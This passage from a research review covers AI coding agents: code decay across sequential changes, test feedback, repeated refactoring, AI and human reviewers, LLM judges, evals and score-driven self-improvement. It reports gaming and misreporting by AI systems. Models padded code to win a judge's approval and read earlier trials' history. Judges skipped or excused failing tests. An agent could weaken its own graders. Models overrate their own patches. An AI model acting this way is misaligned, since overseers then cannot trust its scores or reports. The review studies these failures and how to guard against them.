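Erosion predicts cost only weakly and success hardly at all. If the relationships were linear, erosion's correlation of 0.17 with cost would explain about 3% of the variation, while the number of lines would explain 25%. Other versions of the erosion measure used different limits and weights for length. The best of them predicted the pass rate somewhat better (−0.14) but cost less well (0.10), and the number of lines predicted both better. A team that wants an early warning of expensive changes would therefore do better to look first at the amount of code.

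Decay may still matter despite this evidence. A duplicated rule causes no problems until someone has to change that rule, as in the order service, and the next checkpoint may concern a different part of the program. A correlation with the next change will therefore miss most such problems, and series of three to eight changes leave little time for them to appear.

The average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end. The rise may reflect the compounding cost discussed earlier, but later specifications may also be harder to implement, and an agent has to read more code as a program grows. To separate the effect of code decay from that of harder specifications, an experiment would have to give an agent the same request twice, once on clean code and once on its own earlier code.

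### Real histories and other kinds of feedback

Two studies make that comparison using the histories of real projects. *SWE-Milestone*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference as *EvoClaw*, groups past commits from seven projects into 98 larger tasks, or milestones. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) arranges 963 past pull requests from six Python projects into chains of 3 to 11.

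Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, also start from real Python projects. They chose 100 pairs of versions that are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and gave agents up to 20 rounds to get from the older version to the newer one. Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StaminaBench*, used generated tasks, in which an agent builds a small web server from scratch and then handles up to 100 change requests. Unlike the agents in the code-search example, those in all four studies could get some information from tests:

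| Study | Feedback during the work |
|---|---|
| *SWE-Milestone* | Tests that the agent chooses to run; hidden tests score a copy of each finished milestone |
| Shastry and colleagues | Logs of failing tests, with up to three cycles of work per pull request |
| Chen and colleagues | After each round, a second agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements; neither agent may run tests |
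| Sobal and colleagues | Anything from no feedback to detailed error messages, depending on the experiment |

### The same task on clean code and on the agent's own

In *SWE-Milestone*, scores fell from over 80% when each milestone started from the project's real code to at most 38% when agents built on their own. The *EvoClaw* summary describes the first figure as the share of tasks solved, but both are partial-credit scores. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks older tests:

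precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a milestone has 17 new tests, the average number, and the agent makes 12 of them pass. It scores 0.83 if it breaks no older tests, 0.60 if it breaks 12, and 0.20 if it breaks 100. Each milestone has over 6,000 older tests on average, so one fault in shared code can easily break a hundred.

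The share of milestones that agents completed in full was much lower, at 13.4% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Agents kept making progress on new features throughout the series, but broken tests accumulated faster than agents repaired them. An unrepaired fault can break the same tests at every later milestone, so part of the drop comes from counting one mistake many times. Counting it repeatedly reflects the user's experience, since the fault remains until somebody fixes it, but the agent's new work did not necessarily get worse at the same rate.

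The same experiment gives a better indication than the correlations above of how much work code decay adds. For each milestone, it compares the number of steps an agent took on its own code with the number it took on clean code. Through the early middle of the series, agents needed fewer steps on their own code (a median of about 0.83 times as many) because they already knew the project. The ratio later rose, sharply near the end, as they spent more time debugging. Knowing the code can hide the extra work for a while, so a team that looks only at the first few changes might conclude that decay adds none.

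Shastry and colleagues count a pull request as solved only if all its new tests pass and no older ones break. On a subset of 80 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53 (66.25%) when each started from clean code and 35 (43.75%) when they came in sequence. The other four models also did worse in sequence. Together, the five models solved 57 fewer pull requests in sequence, and 34 of those were in one project, the database tool Sqlglot. In another project, Conan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in sequence, solving all 10 pull requests instead of 8. The average drop is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular codebase.

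Bad code was not the main reason for the failures either. An AI evaluator categorized Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures on pull requests done in sequence, and in 20 of them the agent had gone back to an earlier request. In one, its task was to fix a bug in how the Pandas library reads nested data. It saw passing tests for a feature it had worked on two pull requests earlier, mistook that feature for the current task and rewrote it. These agents kept the whole conversation from one pull request to the next. Starting a fresh session for each change, with the current request stated clearly, might have prevented many of these failures, but it would also have discarded the knowledge that saved steps in *SWE-Milestone*.

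### What test feedback changed

The clearest evidence on feedback comes from Sobal and colleagues, because they varied it while keeping the tasks the same. Each run ends at the first request that the agent fails to complete. With the best-performing agent software, the open model GLM-5 lasted this long on average:

| Feedback | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt per request | 4.5 |
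| Two retries, told only that the tests failed | 10.7 |
| Two retries, with detailed error messages | 57.0 |

If the chance of failure were the same at every request, these averages would mean that about 18%, 9% and 1% of requests failed. Retries alone halve the failure rate, and the error messages eliminate most of the remaining failures. The six other models, all open, also completed far more requests with detailed messages than with minimal ones, though the difference for Devstral Small 2 fell just short of statistical significance.

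This is close to the best case for test feedback. The same program generates the specification and the tests, so the tests cover the requested behaviour closely. The agent is also graded on the same tests it gets as feedback. With the weaker tests of an ordinary project, retries would also let through more bad changes. The experiment measures only behaviour, so a server that survives 57 requests may still be full of duplicated code.

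Chen and colleagues gave the test results to a second agent, which turned them into requirements for the next round. Fixing a test that broke in one round could therefore become a requirement in the next, but the programming agent could not discover the problem before submitting its work. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than 25% of tasks without breaking a working test, and only two Claude Opus models got through more than half. Even a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would give an agent only a 23% chance of getting through 20 rounds cleanly (0.93^20). Letting the agent run the existing tests before submitting would probably catch many of these regressions, since each one makes one of those tests fail.

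The main score is also meant to reward maintainable code. Each round gets a value equal to the share of the missing tests that now pass, or a negative value if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score is a weighted average in which round i has weight γ^i, so a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent reaches 60% in the first round and stays there for two more, while another reaches 20%, 60% and 90%. With γ = 1, the first agent scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the second does, at 0.71 to 0.60. The second agent may have started slowly because it was building a cleaner design that made the later work easier, or it may just be slower, and the score doesn't show which.

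Direct measures of the code suggest that test feedback does little to improve its structure. Chen and colleagues compared agents' code with the human version on the tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, a tool that mostly checks surface conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, which takes complexity into account. Shastry and colleagues returned failing-test logs to their agents and still found more complexity and technical debt in the agents' code than in the human versions. In one project, Gemini 3 Pro solved all seven pull requests in sequence, but the estimated debt in its code rose abruptly towards the end, while the debt in the human code stayed close to zero. These comparisons cover only a few projects in detail, but we would expect this result from tests that check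 only behaviour.

How often an agent uses its feedback also seems to matter. In *SWE-Milestone*, the lowest scores came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files while rarely running tests. But GPT 5.2-Codex, which hardly tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tested constantly, both scored lower than agents that tested moderately often. An agent that is already struggling may run more tests, so this doesn't show that frequent testing is harmful.

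### Differences between model generations

Newer models were better at keeping programs working. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, every provider's newer models scored higher than its older ones. In *SWE-Milestone*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.3% on tasks done in sequence, up from 25.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the same agent software.

Structure did not improve as consistently. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. The five experiments on adding features tested no newer models than these, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the pass rates probably understate what current agents can do. The erosion figures give no clear basis for guessing whether current agents would erode structure more or less.

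### Repeated clean-up and the need for a stopping rule

If agents let code decay as they add features, users could ask them to clean it up. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated requests to do so. They used 60 small Java codebases, of which 50 were reference solutions to textbook problems and 10 were highly graded student projects. In each of ten turns, a simulated user asked the agent to refactor the code (improve it without changing what it does). The wording varied, but the user never said what to improve. Five models were tested, for a total of 3,000 turns.

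Most of the benefit came from the first turn. Complexity, the number of suspicious patterns and estimated technical debt all fell sharply and then levelled off. The agents kept editing, and only 454 of the 3,000 turns left the code unchanged. The later turns added code and increased coupling, the number of other classes each class depends on. On the textbook problems, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes, methods and similar elements to each program and removed fewer than 7.

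Agents also undid their own work. GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 elements per textbook program. Before their first turn without an edit, the five models changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original textbook program contained. These ratios are large because the programs have at most 229 lines. For the student projects, which have roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines, the ratio was 0.5 to 0.9.

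On the textbook problems, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing the code sooner than the other agents, after about three turns on average. But when the user kept asking, it started again and changed nearly seven times as many lines as the original program had. In several replies it wrote that the code needed no more work and edited it in the same turn. More reasoning effort did not stop the excess editing, and more specific requests from a simulated expert increased the number of changes.

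Jiang and colleagues chose this user as a difficult case, and few developers would ask ten times for unspecified improvements to clean code. But a scheduled clean-up job that sends an agent to look for improvements every night does much the same thing. The study also didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards, so the extra turns may have done more harm than the measures show.

The experiment had no rule for accepting or rejecting edits, so every edit stayed in the code. Jiang and colleagues suggest running the old and new versions on the same inputs to check that behaviour is unchanged, and requiring each edit to improve a measure such as complexity or coupling. A team could keep a clean-up only if it passes both checks, and end the job at the first attempt that fails. Since most of the gains came in the first turn, this rule would often end the job after the second. The rule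 should run outside the agent, in whatever sends the requests, because the agents could not be relied on to keep refusing them.

On the student projects, GPT-5.5 split code into new functions or classes about 23 times per project and almost never merged any. In the three-function example, splitting `checkout` in two reduces erosion from 0.67 to zero, so a rule based on erosion alone would reward an agent for splitting every long function. Requiring coupling not to rise would block many of these splits.

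A request with a definite end avoids part of the problem. An agent asked to "clean up the pricing code" can keep going indefinitely, but an agent asked to "put the 10% discount rule in one place" is finished when only one copy of the rule is left and every price is unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the work ended once all the target tests passed, and the stronger models stopped well before the 20-round limit.

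## How well human reviewers and AI reviewers tell good changes from bad

Tests that check prices don't detect a copied discount rule or a 240-line function, so it is largely up to reviewers to catch structural decay, along with the bugs that tests miss. Most of the evidence on human and AI reviewers concerns bugs, because researchers can often confirm later that a bug was real, while experienced reviewers may never agree on whether a design is clumsy.

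### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a single call to a language model, which receives the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and lists any problems. In the order service, the diff for the member discount contains only `member_total` and its tests. A model given only this diff can't detect that `order_total` already contains the 10% rule.

Newer AI reviewers can read the whole codebase. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. Another step checks each suspected problem against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false alarms. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. By default, the system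 looks for bugs that would break the running product and ignores formatting and missing tests. Teams can add their own rules, such as requiring the system to cite the line of code that proves any claim about behaviour.

This reviewer never blocks a merge by itself. It always reports a neutral result, which satisfies GitHub's rule for required checks, even when the review has crashed or timed out. A team that wants to block merges has to write a script that reads the number of serious findings and fails the build.

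Access to the codebase makes a reviewer more accurate. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its own reviewer. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review helped further.

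AI reviewers seldom run code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded the steps ten models took during reviews. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code made up 8%. Running code can answer questions that reading does not. In one review, Claude Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small test project, which proved that a file was missing from the finished program.

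### Why false alarms matter

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that the reviewer finds, as *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines them. A reviewer that comments on every line has perfect recall and is useless. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

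Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 bugs. It takes a developer ten minutes to check a comment, catching a bug saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes a further five minutes:

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 160 |
| Real bugs among them | 10 | 16 |
| Precision | 50% | 10% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| Value of an average comment | +17.5 minutes | −8.5 minutes |
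| Total | 5.8 hours saved | 22.7 hours lost |

Developers who value their time will stop reading the thorough reviewer's comments. If they still read one in four of them, they will find about four bugs, compared with ten from the cautious reviewer. With these figures, a reviewer needs a precision of at least 23% to be worth reading. But if each bug took ten hours to deal with, as it might in a payment system, the thorough reviewer would be well worth reading.

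OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision in the reviewer it released, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues recommend giving up some precision for higher recall in checks used in training, where no person has to read the false alarms.

As with failing tests, a larger share of a reviewer's flags are wrong when the agent improves, because it makes fewer bad changes. Developers may then conclude that an unchanged reviewer has got worse.

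### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues built the largest of these tests from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Half of the 1,000 bugs are ones that human reviewers caught before the merge, and half are ones that people found later. The AI reviewer gets the project as it was at the time, along with the change, and does not know that there is a bug. It succeeds if one of its five highest-ranked findings matches the bug:

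| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past the projects' own reviewers, at an average cost of about $3 per review. It averaged 71.9% across both groups, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

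Part of that improvement comes from reporting more findings. Claude Opus 5 listed about six per review, and Claude Opus 4.6 only about two. When only the top-ranked finding counts, they average 42% and 36%. The benchmark measures only recall, so it doesn't show whether the other findings are real bugs or false alarms. *PROBE* (2026), which has models search whole repositories for bugs, points out that any list of known bugs leaves out those that nobody has fixed yet.

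On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, results fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to models having seen the public projects in training.

Other benchmarks report much lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes that had introduced a known bug, and the best found about a third of the bugs. Most of the gap between this result and Claude Opus 5's probably comes from the systems tested. The best ones used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and some of the nine made a single model call with only the diff as input. The bugs had also survived until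 after the merge, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 36.4% on bugs of that kind in the other benchmark.

Several features of a change affect the odds that an AI reviewer finds its bug. Yang and colleagues estimated each effect while holding the others constant. To make the odds ratios easier to compare, the last column starts from a bug with an even chance of being found:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 50% chance becomes |
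|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| Severe bug | 1.91 | 66% |
| Change larger by one standard deviation | 0.59 | 37% |
| Change is itself a bug fix | 0.52 | 34% |
| Bug affects usability | 0.45 | 31% |

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, reported something about it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one case, all the models approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both described it as working as intended. Agents write fluent descriptions of their own changes, so it may be safer to give the reviewer the original request without the agent's description.

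A prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings, ranked by severity, raised the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found by about five percentage points at roughly the same cost. Setups with several agents gained less and cost much more. The prompt made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, probably because that model already reports more findings.

A review that finds a problem may not lead to a better change. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model from a different provider reviewed an agent's patch, and the agent then decided what to revise. In 40 completed runs on 12 issues, the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. Twelve issues are too few to rule out a worthwhile effect, and a review can also improve code in ways that tests don't measure.

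### What developers do with the comments

The share of comments that developers act on is easier to measure than precision. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. An earlier study of public projects, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), found that 60% of valid comments by people led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. Short comments that were attached to specific lines and included code were the most likely to lead to changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a finding that 60–70% of comments by language models remain unresolved.

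These rates only loosely indicate accuracy. A developer may accept a trivial suggestion because that is easier than arguing, or ignore a real bug because of a deadline. Usefulness ratings can also mislead. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, language models judged 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

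Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so the reviewer's precision could be lower than 99%. The reviewer raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. It reported an average of 7.5 problems in changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50. The large changes had fewer reported problems per line, perhaps because they contain more routine code or because the reviewer misses more in them.

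### Judges that grade tasks, interfaces and whole programs

Some LLM judges give a grade instead of a list of findings. The Qwen team built three such judges to produce training signals and measured how reliable each was.

Its task-quality judge explores a project, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether a task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 91 to 95 out of 100 for judging clarity, but only 75 to 81 for judging whether the tests matched. Matching is harder to judge because the judge has to work out which solutions the tests would accept. Showing it the original fix raised recall from 79% to 87% but lowered precision from 79% to 76%. Roughly a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that did not match the instructions, so a similar judge would be a weak safeguard against outdated tests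 like the one that expects 102.60.

For web pages, the team first used a judge that read the source code and looked at screenshots. It followed a checklist averaging 26 items per task, covering areas such as function, content and layout. The judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of the comparisons between individual pages. Errors on individual pages can cancel out when models are ranked, but not when a rule is used to accept or reject a single change.

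Models learned to get higher scores from this kind of judge by writing longer code, as described earlier. Its replacement tests the page in a real browser. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a program carries them out, and a judge compares the recorded behaviour with the checklist. Models trained with this judge produced better pages and did not pad their code. *The Verification Horizon* notes that the model plans all its actions in advance, a compromise meant to reduce costs and avoid compounding errors. Unlike a human tester, a judge that works this way can't follow up on something unexpected.

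The third judge grades entire programs written from a description. For each of 104 tasks, it had to pick the best of up to four programs, and the original project's tests determined the right answer. Early versions skipped end-to-end tests, fixed bugs before grading the program, or excused failures. Rules against these habits, and against reading too much of the code, raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer list of prohibitions lowered it to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% with the same rules as the 67.4% version, but the programs it passed scored only 61.5% on average on the original tests. Such a judge can help choose between programs, but its approval is poor evidence that a program works.

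### When the writer and the reviewer share blind spots

The same model often both writes and reviews a change, as at OpenAI. It may rate its own work too favorably or overlook the same problems it missed while writing.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and then rate them. In 99% of pairs rated in a new conversation, the patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than the one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the same conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply. The model mainly overrated its wrong patches. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias comes from rating the patch in the conversation that produced it. Moving the review to a new session takes little effort and removes most of this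 bias.

AI reviewers can also favor code written in their own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared when the solutions had a uniform style. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no bias when four models revised text against instructions that a program could check. So the bias seems to matter most when a reviewer has no firm standard to apply.

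The evidence on whether it helps to add a review by a different model is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, because a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair would have found 64% if the two models had missed errors independently, so even different models tend to miss some of the same errors. Only a third of the material was code, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

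Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. In their experiment, one agent combined the findings of three separate reviews. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 60.8% of the bugs, and a mixture of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 59.8%. A single review found 57.3% at less than a third of the cost. Much of the code was written before coding agents existed, so the experiment compares reviewers but provides little evidence of how well a model reviews its own code.

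In OpenAI's data, authors acted on 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. When the reviewer had less time to think, its recall also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both. The gap could come from blind spots the reviewer shares with Codex, but Codex may also make different mistakes from people, or its users may care less about small flaws in code they did not write.

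### What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to label 60 comments from an AI reviewer, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. An LLM judge matched the majority of the experts on 71.7% of the comments. Much of an AI judge's apparent error may therefore come from the lack of a clear human standard.

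In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers reviewed either one large change or the same work split into coherent parts. Those who reviewed the split version reported fewer false problems and explored the surrounding code more, but found no more defects. Splitting may help AI reviewers more, given how much their recall falls as changes get larger, but the study didn't test any.

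An AI review does not always make a human reviewer more accurate. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers who started from a ChatGPT review found no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone. ChatGPT had missed some of the severe problems. Yang and colleagues summarise what is probably the same experiment and add that the AI reviews drew attention to minor problems and saved no time. Current AI reviewers miss far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did in 2024, but a person who reads the AI's list first may still search less carefully for problems it leaves out. A team can avoid this by showing the list only after the person has finished their own review.

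Research on how people review agents' code has mostly measured review activity. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. More rounds could mean worse code or more careful reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most trusted agents' pull requests less than other people's at first but checked both in much the same ways. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares review activity but does not assess the quality of the reviews. None of the three papers measures how many defects people catch in agent-written code, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for controlled experiments.

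### Where each kind of reviewer is stronger

Yang and colleagues also compared which bugs people and AI reviewers caught. People did relatively better on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.7) and relatively worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability problems (0.59). Yang and colleagues report that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure is largely a result of how they built the benchmark. People caught every bug in the first half by definition, so the combined rate is the average of 100% for that half and Claude Opus 5's 64.2% for the second.

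The problems an AI reviewer comments on most may not be the ones it is best at finding. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 reviews from one AI system with human reviews. Security made up 2.0% of the AI reviews and 19.1% of the human reviews, while code design made up 16.2% of the AI reviews and 3.6% of the human reviews. When the AI did raise security or correctness, engineers acted on its comments about as often as on human comments. A team can correct this kind of imbalance with instructions, as Anthropic does by telling its reviewer to focus on bugs.

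AI reviewers that comment often on design may also judge it poorly. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on choosing between two solutions that differed in qualities such as modularity and readability. The models often preferred one option when they read a description of it and the other when they saw the code. Many of the more consistent models changed their choice when the order of the options changed. A team should ask for such a verdict in both orders and ignore it if the answers differ.

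In the order service, an AI reviewer that can read the whole codebase has a good chance of noticing a bug that gives everyone an extra 5% discount, since it is severe and visible in the diff. The reviewer could also find the copied rule if instructed to look for duplicates, but someone who knows the shop's plans has to decide whether the copy is a mistake. A sensible acceptance rule would be to run the AI reviewer on every change and, if it reports a severe bug, hold the merge until the author fixes the bug or shows with a test that it isn't one. An agent that has to reproduce a reported bug with a test before fixing it is also less likely to add code for a problem that doesn't exist.

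## Evals and live use as signals for improvement

Suppose the order service's chat assistant can answer questions and issue refunds. A test can check a price the assistant quotes, but two different replies to a complaint may both be good. Teams judge changes to such software with evals before release and with data from real customers afterward.

### Turning failures into tasks

An eval is most useful if its tasks come from real failures. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version, sorting the errors into types and counting each type. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. Later, when the remaining improvements are small, the team needs more and harder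 tasks.

Suppose the shop's records show that the assistant refunded an order that had already shipped, although the shop's policy is to wait for the return. The team can turn this into a task that includes the customer's message and a test database with a shipped order. The assistant passes if the database contains no refund and the reply explains how to return the item. Anthropic considers a task clear enough if two experts would independently give the same verdict on any result. The team should also write a reference solution that passes, to prove that the task is solvable.

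The eval also needs the opposite case, an unshipped order that the assistant should refund at once. Otherwise an agent could raise the score by making the assistant refuse every refund. For the same reason, Anthropic's eval for web search included questions that the model should answer without searching.

Each task needs one or more graders. Here a few lines of code can check the database for a refund, and an LLM judge can assess whether the reply explains the return. A person should regularly review a sample of the judge's verdicts. Anthropic prefers code graders wherever they work, and advises grading the result instead of the steps because agents often find unexpected but valid approaches.

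Faults in an eval can make an agent's score too low or too high. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After a researcher fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials, so each trial should start from a clean copy.

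### Comparing two versions

Language models give different answers to the same question, so a team should run each task several times. If the assistant succeeds in 75% of trials, the chance of at least one success in three trials is 98%, but the chance of three successes is only 42%. The 98% figure matters when a person can pick the best of several drafts, and the 42% figure matters when a customer makes three similar requests and expects a correct answer each time.

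To find out whether a change helped, the team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. If both versions have a 75% chance of success on each of 40 tasks, and each runs every task once, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 9.7 percentage points. Five trials per task reduce it to 4.3 points. A real improvement of five points would be too small to distinguish from random variation in the first case and still hard to recognise in the second. More trials can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, since even a precise result on 40 refund requests wouldn't show whether the change made answers about delivery worse.

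The agent should work on one part of the tasks, and the acceptance rule should use another part that the agent never sees. Both parts should cover the same topics, but different wordings of one complaint should go in the same part. Otherwise, the agent will in effect have seen the held-out case. A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use, as explained earlier, so the team should keep adding cases from recent conversations.

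### Measuring progress, guarding behaviour and retiring tasks

Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which measure what a system is learning to do, from regression evals, which check that it can still do what it did before. The pass rate should start low on a capability eval, to leave room for improvement, and stay close to 100% on a regression eval. An acceptance rule for the assistant could require a clear gain on the held-out capability tasks and no real loss on the regression tasks.

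The second condition needs to allow for occasional failures. If the assistant passes each of 100 regression tasks 98% of the time, it passes all of them in only 13% of runs, so requiring a perfect run would reject most harmless changes. As with flaky tests, the team can rerun the failing tasks many times on both versions and reject the change only if the new version does clearly worse.

When the assistant reliably passes a capability task, the team can move the task to the regression eval. Once the assistant passes every solvable task in a capability eval, the eval can no longer measure progress, and its scores become misleading even before then. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tasks didn't measure the model's gains on longer work, so the company built a new eval.

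A task should be removed when the policy it is based on changes, or it will mark correct answers wrong, as the outdated test for a price of 102.60 does. If no version ever passes a task, the task is probably broken. A whole eval needs replacing if its score keeps rising while customers keep making the same complaints.

### From corrections to code changes

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind. Tax AI drafts US tax returns for a network of accounting firms. Accountants correct the drafts before filing, and the system records what it proposed, what the accountant changed and what went into the filed return. It then groups similar corrections. If accountants keep filling in the number of days a property was rented, for example, the missing field becomes a small eval. Codex looks for the cause, proposes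 a fix and runs both the new eval and the regression evals, and an engineer reviews the pull request.

Many corrections do not point to a fault in the software. An accountant may prefer a different treatment, or another program may have carried over a value from last year. The accountants therefore helped the engineers separate real errors from ordinary differences, and unclear cases go back to the product team. An agent that tried to remove every difference would fit the software to noise.

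At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did, even though the system had moved on to harder returns. These results come from live work, so overfitting the evals can't explain them. But there was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from Codex and how much from the engineers, who were closely involved. Accuracy was also measured against the filed return, so an error the accountant overlooked counts as a success.

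Codex's working copy contains the graders, and Codex may change a grader that counts ordinary differences as failures. This is sometimes the right fix, but it also lets Codex pass by weakening the check, so changes to graders deserve closer review than changes to the product.

### Searches that follow a score

Some systems automate the whole cycle and make hundreds of changes, guided mainly by a score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool from which the models build further versions.

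*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a coding agent's own code. It started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit whole files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive read the logs of its benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The underlying language model stayed the same. The new features included finer editing tools and a step that made several attempts and had a model choose the best.

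| System and target | Gain in the score | Result outside the search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, part of Gemini's training code | 23% faster | Training time fell by 1% |
| AlphaEvolve, classifiers that monitor Gemini | Lower error on validation data | Closed about half of the gap to the best possible error on test data |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot coding tasks | 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks | 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark |
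| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% | The same agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9% |

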